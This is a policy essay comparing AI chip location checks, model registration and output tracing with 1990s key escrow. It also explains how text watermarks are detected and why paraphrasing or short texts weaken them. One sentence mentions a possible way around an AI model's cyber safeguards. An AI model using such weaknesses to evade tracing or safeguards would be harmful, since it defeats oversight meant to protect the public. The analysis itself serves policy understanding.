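In December 2025 the regulator announced that over 700 "large model products" had completed filing, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at the end of the year at 748 services, 446 of them filed in 2025. The number of separately trained models may be lower, because these figures count services. Another 435 applications had gone through local registration, a lighter procedure for companies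 whose products call an approved model that another company has already filed.

### What the US federal orders contain

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which included reporting requirements for AI developers, summarised in Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). No federal register of models exists. Graylin and Rosenwasser, in their comparison of national policies, say that Trump's December 2025 order proposed one, but they misread it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "reporting and disclosure standard" that would override conflicting state laws.

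Such a standard could in theory include a register. But the order also directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information, which makes a register seem less likely. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, told Congress that the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

The order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review. It works as follows:

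1. Officials use a classified process to measure AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together.

The 30 days therefore run before the early release to partners, and the public release may come later still. The order also states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing, but this does not rule out officials blocking a model under another law.

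Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that on 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The Commerce Department later reversed its decision on Fable 5. The order was the first use of American export controls on an AI model instead of the chips that train it, and it relied on the same branch of law that had once restricted encryption software.

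The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold was also classified, and that officials would share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A smaller company might therefore not know whether its next model is covered until it asks. The framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). California's rules cover open models that are large enough, because the legal definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy it.

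Congress may go further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. The blocking power would amount to licensing if a company had to wait for a decision before releasing its model, rather than being free to release it unless officials objected.

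### Three ways to trace an output

Registration gives an authority information about a model or its maker. Output tracing starts with content of unknown origin, such as an essay or a photograph, and is meant to establish whether AI made it, which model did, or who was using that model.

**Watermarks** are statistical signals in the content itself. Researchers at the University of Maryland published a well-known method for text in 2023. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but whole words make the method easier to follow:

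1. Before the model picks a word, software combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into two halves, one of them favoured.
2. The software slightly raises the probability of every favoured word, and the model picks as usual.
3. The next word produces a new division, so no word is favoured all the time and readers notice nothing odd.
4. Later, a detector with the key recreates each division and counts the favoured words. It needs neither the model nor the user's prompt.

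Someone who wrote 200 words without the key would hit the favoured half about 100 times. Suppose the detector counts 140:

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07

distance from chance = (140 − 100) ÷ 7.07 ≈ 5.7 standard deviations

The probability of getting 140 or more favoured words by luck is about 1 in 130 million. A detector that flagged every text with at least 115 would wrongly flag about 2% of human-written essays, or 20,000 in a million.

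The signal is much weaker in short messages. With the same 70% share of favoured words, a 20-word message contains 14, compared with the 10 expected by chance. That is 1.8 standard deviations above chance, and a count at least that high happens by luck about 6% of the time. The signal is also weak when the model has little choice of words, as when it recites a famous poem. Paraphrasing also weakens it. For images, the software instead makes small changes across the pixels that a trained detector can recognise.

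**Provenance metadata** is a signed record attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. It relies on the same kind of digital signature as chip attestation:

1. The AI tool writes a record of how and when it made the file.
2. It computes a hash of the content, adds this to the record, and signs the record with its private key.
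3. If someone edits the picture in compatible software, that software adds its own signed record and keeps the earlier one.
4. A viewer's program checks the signatures, confirms that the signers are on a list it trusts, and recomputes the hash to see whether anything has changed.

A valid record can hold far more detail than a watermark and can be read without statistical guesswork. But the record is separate from the content itself, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and a missing record doesn't prove anything about the content's origin. As with chips, someone with a stolen or misused key could sign a false record.

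**Provider logs** require no mark at all. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do the following:

1. It stores each output, or a fingerprint of it, with the time and the user's account.
2. An investigator brings it a suspicious text or image.
3. The company searches its records for an exact or close match.
4. If it finds one, it looks up the account, which may lead to a phone number, a payment card or an internet address.

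Comparing content with a company's records of what its model produced can work even when a watermark has failed. The investigator has to know which company to ask, and the company has to have kept the records. This method doesn't help with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the company receives no record of what a copy on someone's own computer produces.

### From "made by AI" to a person's name

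The term "watermarking" often covers marks that reveal very different things. If every company used one shared key, a mark would show only that AI produced the content, not which model did. A separate key for each model would identify the model, which would help a regulator find the source of a dangerous output without learning who requested it. A separate key for each account would identify the account, and possibly the user.

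Identifying users also takes stronger evidence. Suppose a service with a million accounts gives each its own key, and a detector tries every key on the 200-word text. The chance that at least one innocent account reaches 140 favoured words is about 1 in 130. With a billion accounts, seven or eight would reach it by chance. A 400-word text with the same share of favoured words would reduce the risk of any false match to below one in a million, but many messages that police might want to trace are much shorter.

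If a company marks each image with a unique number and records which account made it, anyone with both the image and access to the records can identify the user, even though the mark contains no name. Most people who see the number can't identify the user from it alone. The important questions for civil liberties are therefore whether the law requires a unique mark on each item and whether it requires the company to keep the matching records. Neither the unique mark nor the records are needed to warn viewers that a picture is synthetic.

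### Labelling laws in force in December 2026

The EU's marking duty is the least personal, because the mark only has to show that the content is artificial. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a detectable, machine-readable form. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, with looser rules for art and satire.

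Graylin and Rosenwasser give August 2026 as the starting date for Article 50, which is correct for new systems. For systems that were already on the market, a later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirement to add machine-readable marks until 2 December 2026, and that postponement has just ended. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply. The Commission published the first draft of the code in December 2025. It combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark, on the ground that no single technique was good enough. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover.

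California's SB 942 requires more detail but covers less content. Legislators postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. Where feasible, each disclosure must give the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The company must also offer a free detection tool, which must not reveal personal information found in the content. The law does not require a log linking the identifier to an account, though the marking duty doesn't stop a company from keeping one. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users any provenance data they find in files and must not knowingly remove it.

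China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, go furthest towards tracing output to the user. AI companies must add visible or audible labels to content that might mislead people, and put the provider's name or code and a content number in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for that metadata and warn users about content that carries it. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the company must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require companies to verify their users' real identities.

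Chinese authorities have also connected labelling to registration. Zhitong Caijing (2025) reported that Beijing's regulator had told companies to display the name and filing number of the model behind each application and to label what the application generates. By then, 209 services had registered in Beijing alone. If an application complies, someone can trace a labelled picture to a provider and a filed model, and the authorities can ask the provider which verified customer made it.

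## The view that mandated verification would repeat key escrow

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made the best-known comparison between controls on those chips and key escrow. In its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company called the Clipper chip a "debacle" that "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors". Nvidia published the statement after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, and directed it at people who wanted outsiders to be able to disable GPUs remotely.

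Nvidia's GPUs run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so anyone who gained control of a kill switch could do physical harm. Nvidia calls a switch built into the hardware "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Governments and manufacturers worked together to eliminate Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities. Nvidia argues that a kill-switch mandate would force companies to add a vulnerability, when the law normally requires them to fix such weaknesses. The company doesn't object to features that let people locate or wipe a lost phone, because they are optional and the owner controls them.

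### Kill switches and location checks

The statement doesn't mention location checks or the Chip Security Act, and much of it doesn't apply to them. A chip that fails a timing check keeps running. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's reply to the bill's critics, quotes a clause under which the bill can't be read to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The March 2026 version has a similar rule, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged a vote for the bill. An intruder who broke into a location service might falsify a chip's position or learn where a company keeps its hardware, but could not use the timing check to turn off a hospital scanner.

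The fear of a later kill switch has some basis in the Senate bill. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, section 4(b) requires the Commerce and Defense Departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center writes as if manufacturers would then have to install a kill switch, but the section only orders a study. The protective clause is also weaker than the bill's supporters suggest, because it limits only what this Act requires, and Congress could pass another law after reading the study.

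Nvidia's point about consent also applies to location checks. A legally required check is not optional, even if it is ordinary software that the owner installs. A June 2026 text on the House Rules Committee's website would require that reports to the government cover attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify" a mechanism, so an owner who removed one could be asked why.

By the same standard, Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, is no longer optional for everyone. A neocloud outside the United States must now accept it to get Nvidia's chips, and it makes little practical difference to that company whether a supplier or a government imposes the requirement. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg, which described the new compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

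### The industry's interests

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) is more cautious and doesn't mention Clipper. John Neuffer, the association's chief executive, called the on-chip mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible, and objected to "blanket mandates" for them. He added that rushing unproven security features into law could undermine global trust in American chips and the effort to export American AI technology.

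An objection to untested technology no longer applies once the technology is tested, whereas Nvidia says it will never accept a backdoor. The association's complaint about on-chip mechanisms also became much less relevant later that month, when the House committee agreed to accept on-site audits instead. Its warning about trust still applies, since foreign customers may dislike American inspectors as much as American software. *DQ India's The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes a similar distinction, accepting that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations but warning that a government mandate would make American control over the technology appear to deepen.

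Nvidia and the association's other members have money at stake. The fear of losing foreign customers that Transformer describes gives Nvidia a reason to exaggerate, but the company also knows unusually well what its customers would refuse to buy. Companies that opposed key recovery in the 1990s also wanted to protect foreign sales, and that did not make their security arguments wrong.

A better reason for caution is that a company's interests can change. Whittaker (2024) argues in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* that the campaigners who defeated key escrow trusted industry too much and saw government as the only threat. Companies won the right to use strong encryption and then built businesses on collecting personal data, which governments could quietly request. Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, also recalls the allegation that the NSA paid RSA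 $10 million to put a vulnerability into its encryption software. RSA's Jim Bidzos had been one of the most prominent opponents of key recovery.

### Critics outside the chip industry

Whittaker takes the traditional position on encryption, that governments cannot "undermine a network in one location without corrupting it in all others". By this reasoning, a British law could endanger the Belarusian government-in-exile. Whittaker was talking about private messages, not chip tracking, and the argument applies to chips only if a required chip function creates a weakness that others can exploit.

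The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandated verification would repeat key escrow. Manufacturers sell the same chips to American and allied governments, so an attacker who learned to exploit the tracking function might locate military computers as well as smuggled ones. Older chips could remain vulnerable after regulators had updated the rules. The Center cites the Clipper chip as a precedent, but wrongly says that the flaw Blaze discovered let intruders in, when it let users evade the escrow.

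In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, government relations strategist Hoefer (2025) worries more about wasted effort. Hoefer says honest American companies would pay for the system and report false alarms, while smugglers continued to hide behind shell companies. Hoefer also claims that a chip can send location pings through a proxy, but this does not defeat the timing method, because a detour only adds delay. The more serious problem is that a correct location may not reveal who is using the chip. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American cloud company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

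Hoefer would rather Congress fund better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services. Those measures might reveal more about a chip's user than a ping could. They would also require collecting more information about customers, so they are not obviously better for privacy.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which fought the encryption export rules in court, does not appear to have taken a public position on chip tracking. Nor does the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group. Academic cryptographers do not seem to have organised against it as they did against Clipper. Their silence does not imply approval, but it means that most of those who now cite Clipper as an argument against chip tracking were not involved in defeating Clipper.

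### The premises of the argument

Together, these objections form one argument, although no single critic makes all of it. The table lists the argument's premises and shows which ones the case against each kind of mandate depends on.

| Premise | Chip attestation | Model registration | Output tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner cannot remove the function | Needed; true of built-in checks but not of on-site audits | Not needed; filing adds nothing to the model | Needed; truer of watermarks than of metadata |
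| A few keys and authorities hold all the trust | Needed; chip makers and whoever runs the landmarks | Needed; government offices hold files instead of keys | Needed; companies hold watermark keys and user records |
| Attackers and later governments will want it | Needed, especially for the fear of a kill switch | Needed; most of the case rests on it | Needed, especially if marks lead to users |
| Foreign buyers will leave | Needed for the commercial objection | Barely needed; the duty falls on the developer | Useful but not essential; users could choose unmarked services |
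| Determined evaders will escape | Needed to show that smugglers would not be caught | Needed only if developers can hide large models | Needed to show that deceptive content would stay unmarked |

The premises about removal, concentrated trust and later demand support the claim that a mandate would do harm, and they are much stronger together. A central authority is less dangerous if owners can switch the function off, and a function that nobody wants to abuse does little damage even if it is permanent. The premises about buyers and evaders support the separate claim that the mandate would fail, and either premise could be enough on its own. For example, if every smuggler escaped the mandate, it would fail no matter how many honest customers stayed.

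Critics argue that most owners can't remove the function but evaders will escape it, because most owners obey the law and lack the skill to tamper with a chip, while a smuggling network has money, experts and no reason to obey. The mandate then burdens the people it was not meant to catch. Clipper had the same problem, since criminals could buy something else.

The argument also does not depend on finding a bug like the one in Clipper. Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed even if the chip had worked perfectly, because of the key database and the cost of the hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) notes that researchers have yet to show how to build a door that opens only in lawful circumstances. This is strong evidence against exceptional access, but a chip that signs its location need not contain a door to its data. Critics who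 apply the lesson to attestation have to show that the signing function could give someone more than a location.

The analogy is weaker for registration, because registering a model does not change how it runs or add a hidden function for an attacker to trigger. An attacker could still steal the confidential risk summaries that developers send to California, and a later government could turn the notice requirement into a licensing requirement. But American encryption rules became less strict, so their history does not show that registration must grow stricter.

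Output tracing most resembles key escrow when a company gives each item a unique mark and records which user made it. As with escrowed keys, a third party then holds information about private individuals that the state can obtain with legal authority. A shared watermark creates no such record. This is probably the best use of the Clipper comparison. Nvidia sells chips and the Semiconductor Industry Association represents chip companies, so they have little to say about it.

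### How much the state needed access

Opponents of key escrow also argued that officials had exaggerated how often encryption stopped investigations. If it rarely did, they argued, even a small risk from escrow was not worth taking. In 2011, Blaze supported this argument with the annual federal report on wiretaps. According to the report, police had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases the previous year, and it had not prevented them from recovering evidence in any of them.

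The figures stayed low for several more years. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) counted seven state cases and six federal cases in 2015. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists far more, with 229 state cases and 296 federal cases. Police failed to decipher the messages in 217 of the state cases and 269 of the federal cases.

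| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Cases with encryption | Share | Cases police could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% | At least 4 |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 22% | 425 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% | 486 |

Blaze's figure was good evidence that the disaster that officials predicted in the 1990s had not happened by 2010. But it is no longer evidence that encryption rarely blocks a wiretap. In 2025, police could not read the messages in 93% of the cases where they encountered encryption. Those unreadable cases made up 28% of all authorised wiretaps.

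Even these numbers are rough. Prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the wiretaps that judges reported authorising in 2025. If those are part of the 1,735, as they seem to be, police encountered encryption in about 37% of the remaining cases. Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping* quotes a 2021 Federal Judicial Center study warning that every county prosecutor might interpret the reporting form differently. The totals also exclude warrantless surveillance for foreign intelligence.

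More importantly, the wiretap count covers only messages intercepted in transit. When police seize a locked phone or ask a company for an encrypted backup, they normally use a search warrant or another legal order, so the case is not counted. The FBI's dispute with Apple over the San Bernardino iPhone, for example, would not have been included. Police may also forgo a wiretap if they expect the messages to be unreadable, which would lower the count further.

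The wiretap count also misses some of what police gain from modern technology. The Congressional Research Service lists telephone records, which can show whom a suspect called and which cell towers the phone used, and cloud data that the provider keeps a key to. Blaze argued that investigators had adapted to encryption by looking for an unencrypted copy on one of the computers involved. Some of the 486 unreadable wiretaps may therefore have been part of successful investigations. Arrests from wiretaps rose 3% in 2025, to 5,633, even though the number of wiretaps fell 24%. The report has no figure for how many of those arrests depended on reading a message.

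It is harder to accuse officials of inventing the chip-smuggling problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The scale of the smuggling is still uncertain.

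Past cases are a poor guide to whether registration is needed. California and New York are trying to prevent catastrophes larger than any AI developers have caused so far, so a low count of past disasters would not prove the laws unnecessary. The incident reports that developers must file could provide better evidence, but they are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will have difficulty checking whether officials are exaggerating again.

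## The view that verification differs from a backdoor

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject the comparison with Clipper because a location check doesn't unlock anything. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says it opposes backdoors, kill switches and spyware as much as Nvidia does. The fund, the bill's sponsors, and analysts at the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argue that chip verification differs from key escrow in what it reveals, what it controls, who has to comply and how reliably it must work.

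### Location and content

Clipper's access field carried a serial number that identified the telephone and an encrypted key that unlocked the call. The clearest difference between the two policies is that a chip's reply to a location check identifies the chip but carries no key to its data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund compares the check to temperature monitoring, which runs separately from a chip's AI work. Someone who stole a year of these replies would know roughly where the chips had been but could not read any of the files on them.

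Supporters disagree about how precise the location would be. The Fund says about 50 miles, or 80 km, while the Heritage Foundation expects the timing method to identify the country. For a single landmark to show that a chip was within 80 km, the reply would have to arrive within:

2 × 80 km ÷ 200 km per ms = 0.8 ms

That includes the time the chip takes to sign. It would require a landmark in almost every city with a large data centre, so Heritage's estimate is more realistic for a worldwide system. Heritage's estimate is also better for privacy and is enough for most smuggling cases.

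The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that operators already record each GPU's temperature and power use, and that power patterns could reveal when a company trains its models. Nvidia promotes such monitoring to its customers, so the point about hypocrisy is fair. The example also shows that data about a machine can reveal its owner's activities without exposing any content.

The Fund's claim about who would receive the data is weaker. The Fund says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But even the 2025 bill would have let the Commerce Department verify and record who owned the chips and where they were, as congress.wiki's *Chip Security Act* notes. The House committee's version would add reports of failed checks that nobody could resolve.

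### Scarce chips and copyable software

Anyone with a copy of an encryption program can make another. Philip Zimmermann's free program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) quickly spread around the world in the early 1990s, although exporting it without a licence was a crime. Jarvis and Martin cite a June 1993 industry survey, conducted two months after the Clipper announcement, that counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones.

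An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can't be downloaded the way encryption software can. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites estimates that the Chinese company Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, when yearly Chinese demand for a single Nvidia model, the H20, was 1.8 million. A rule that binds a few chip designers therefore covers most of the world's supply, at least until Chinese production catches up.

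A historical comparison from RAND, an American research organisation, supports this distinction. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) asked which features of four earlier technologies mattered most to attempts to govern them.

| Technology | Poses safety or security risks | Has both civilian and military uses | Is hard for new developers to enter | Has physical assets that governments can control |
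|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Encryption is the only one of the four technologies without physical assets that governments could control. Governments could count fissile material and detect nuclear tests, but encryption consisted mainly of knowledge, algorithms and software. Export controls probably slowed its spread, Vermeer writes, but motivated users could still get it, and they may have been the users security agencies worried about most.

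Clipper was an attempt to tie encryption to a sealed chip that the government could control. It failed because people could get similar protection from ordinary software. A company that wants to train a large AI model can't replace 10,000 GPUs with a program, so chips give a government more control than Clipper could.

However, the models trained on these chips are as easy to copy as PGP. A cluster in Malaysia could pass every location check while it trained a model for a Chinese customer, who would then download the weights. Congress is considering a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that addresses part of this problem. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), it would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

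Vermeer urges caution about imitating encryption governance because it is difficult to control anything that people can copy, including model weights, and because encryption policy set national security against the economy. In 1979, after a public row over its attempts to restrict research, the NSA began talking openly with academics and reached an agreement on limited security reviews. That agreement broke down over the next two decades, as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption and companies felt shut out of the decisions. American software companies lost sales, and many people stopped trusting the NSA. The rules also left weak "export-grade" ciphers in technical standards, and researchers were still finding related vulnerabilities in 2023.

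The economic warning applies to chips even though they are physical, because Nvidia and its trade association also say that the rules would drive away foreign customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that verification would increase exports, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise refuse. Without it, they must either block sales to countries where smuggling is common or accept that some chips will reach China. The argument is plausible, but foreign buyers would benefit only if officials actually approved more sales.

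Vermeer also considers a future in which developers can build dangerous models on general-purpose hardware. Controls on specialised chips would then achieve much less, and AI would be more like encryption than it is now.

### Who has to comply

Key escrow was meant for telephones that people used for private conversations. The Chip Security Act would apply to companies that export advanced chips. The Heritage Foundation stresses that these companies would only have to detect and report possible diversion, without handing over consumer data. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has described a system in which data centres would answer cryptographic challenges to confirm that their chips were present, according to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025).

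It is less clear whether the rules would affect private individuals. AI Frontiers says that the export controls are aimed at specialised chips like the H100, not the standard GPUs in gaming computers, but 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* describes the bill as covering high-end gaming GPUs too. If the bill does cover them, some of the tracked chips will be in people's homes. Those homes would mostly be outside the United States, because the duty applies to exported chips, so most of the people affected couldn't vote against the politicians who impose it.

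Escrow was in one respect more restrained than location verification. Jarvis and Martin point out that police needed probable cause and a judge's warrant before they could get a key, so escrow was not meant for finding suspects. A location system checks every covered chip, whether or not anyone suspects its owner. Checking everyone is easier to justify for equipment in a data centre than for telephone calls, but mainly because the check reveals so little.

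### Leads from an imperfect check

An escrow system that worked for most telephones was no help to police if the suspect used another kind. A location check, by contrast, can miss many smuggled chips and still be useful, because one chip in the wrong place may expose the company that diverted a whole shipment. The Heritage Foundation argues that even imperfect checks would make smuggling harder, more expensive and easier to detect. The CSET researchers also expect the checks to produce leads rather than proof.

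Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually re-export chips through a shell company or distributor, often in Malaysia. The sales records then show a legitimate delivery, so a failed check is a valuable lead because it could be the first sign that the chips went elsewhere.

Suppose that a smuggler diverts 100 servers and that each has only a 5% chance of failing its check. The chance that at least one fails is:

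1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

This assumes that the failures are independent, which is optimistic. A smuggler who found a way to fool the check could use it on all 100 servers, and the chance of a lead might then be close to zero. CSIS complained that the 2025 bill did not say how companies would verify a location if someone had compromised the chip's secure hardware. A false pass might be worse than no check, because inspectors would have less reason to visit.

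Honest owners would produce leads too. If a million chips each had a 0.1% chance of failing by accident in a given month, investigators would get about 1,000 false alarms that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to follow up at least some of them, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund itself says the bureau lacks the resources to stop smuggling.

Some supporters make tracking chips sound easier than it is. Heritage compares it to tracking pizzas and Ubers, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by 3DTested, compares it to tracking Amazon packages. But Amazon can track a package because it controls the delivery and the customer wants the package to arrive, whereas a smuggler has the chip and wants to hide it.

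### Foster's account of Nvidia's view

Foster has given the most striking evidence that companies could comply. He is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, and he said in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Foster's later claim that Nvidia staff privately agreed, which MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, is harder to check. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the staff put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment.

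The claim is not very surprising. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". Foster goes further and says the company could carry out the measures in the bill. But a company may be able to run location checks and still be unable to stop smugglers from defeating them, and the trade association's word "infeasible" could refer to either task.

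Foster's plans are awkward for the other supporters. In 2025 he wanted regulators to stop chips without the proper export licence from booting. According to Newsroom America, he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. This would be a form of remote licensing, and Nvidia could reasonably call it a kill switch. The Chip Security Act doesn't create a kill switch, but at least one of its sponsors hopes to go further than the Act does.

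### Baker's defence of key escrow

Supporters of chip verification mostly accept that key escrow was a mistake and argue that their policy is different. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, questions whether escrow had to fail. He told Jarvis and Martin in an interview that nobody had looked closely at the industry's claim that foreigners would refuse to buy escrowed products. For example, the government could have offered to keep the keys for products sold in Turkey in that country, where Turkish courts would control access to them. Baker thinks that nobody wanted to work out such a compromise, and that nobody would have trusted the NSA's opinion of the market anyway.

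This might have reassured some foreign governments, but every participating country would have needed its own store of keys, and each store would have been a target for thieves. With Clipper, one unit key was enough to hear both speakers, so a Turkish court order could have exposed what an American said on a call to Istanbul. By late 1997 the European Commission had also rejected escrow because it feared that people would avoid doing business online. Jarvis and Martin conclude that the companies' fear of losing foreign markets was valid.

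A similar compromise would be easier for chips. A foreign government or a neutral organisation could run the landmarks in its own country, and a thief who broke into one would find no keys to private data.

Baker also argues that strong encryption has done real harm. "We were right," Baker says of the NSA's warnings, because criminals and terrorists now use encryption that the authorities can't break. Baker gave no figures, but the rise in unreadable wiretaps since 2015 supports the claim that encryption now obstructs investigations much more often. That rise does not show that escrow would have solved the problem, since the criminals who most wanted privacy could have used something else.

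Other interviewees disagreed with Baker about the 1990s. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and publicly supported Clipper, said the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, said subverting encryption would be more dangerous today because much more than private email and credit card numbers now depends on secure communications.

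Jarvis and Martin suggest that policymakers had to decide whether the benefit to the government justified accepting some added weakness, not just whether the weakness existed. A location check probably adds less weakness than escrow did, but its benefit is uncertain.

### Registration and output tracing

Western registration laws share some of the features that supporters claim for chip checks. The required documents describe a company's models and contain no user messages, and only a few developers can afford training runs above the thresholds. China's filing system is an exception because its regulator is concerned with what chatbots tell the public.

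Copying a model has little effect on a register that only records who trained the original. Copying would matter if registration became licensing, because an authority might then have to stop people from sharing model files it had not approved. Vermeer warns against relying on this kind of control, and notes that the government failed to stop the spread of open-source encryption.

Partial compliance is also less reassuring for registration than for chips, because the California and New York laws are meant to help prevent catastrophes, and a single unreported model could cause one. An incident report from one developer can still be useful even if another developer hides its own incidents.

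The supporters' arguments are weakest for output tracing. A shared watermark reveals even less than a chip's location does, but a unique mark can identify a user when matched to account records. A company's logs may also contain the text itself, whereas an escrow agency held only key components, and police still had to intercept the call.

Watermarking also can't rely on scarcity, because people can copy an open-weight model and run it without the software that adds the watermark, just as they could use PGP instead of Clipper. The legal duty to mark content falls mainly on AI companies, but the records identify their customers, who may number in the millions.

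Imperfect tracing can still be useful for labelling, since viewers benefit if most synthetic pictures are marked. Using it to identify people is riskier, because a false match between a text and an account could make an innocent person a suspect. That is more serious than a false alarm about a chip, which may take its owner an afternoon to resolve with an inspector.

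## The view that design and legal limits decide the outcome

Some researchers accept that governments will want to verify facts about AI chips, but think the form of the check determines whether it repeats key escrow. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the Clipper chip as a hardware mechanism to avoid and Apple's Secure Enclave as one to imitate. The Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones, allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. Owners can't easily alter either device, but Clipper also gave officials a way into private calls.

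In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson from an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers. They expect people to distrust anything that resembles Clipper, and think a plan without strong protection against government abuse may fail as Clipper did. Kulp was a fellow at RAND, but the report does not represent RAND's views.

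Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could use computing power to govern AI, has urged people to temper their enthusiasm for mechanisms built into chips. The workshop report gives some engineering reasons for caution. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and any sealed case has to let the heat out. While the mechanisms are being developed, manufacturers also keep making chips without them, so the stock of chips that are harder to govern grows every year.

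### The flexible guarantee design

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which is meant to do the job of a neutral inspector inside the computer. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how it would work:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-resistant enclosure. If someone tries to break in, the device erases its secrets, including the private key it signs with. It could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. The break-in sensors are separate from the other electronics, so that nobody can trigger the erasure remotely.
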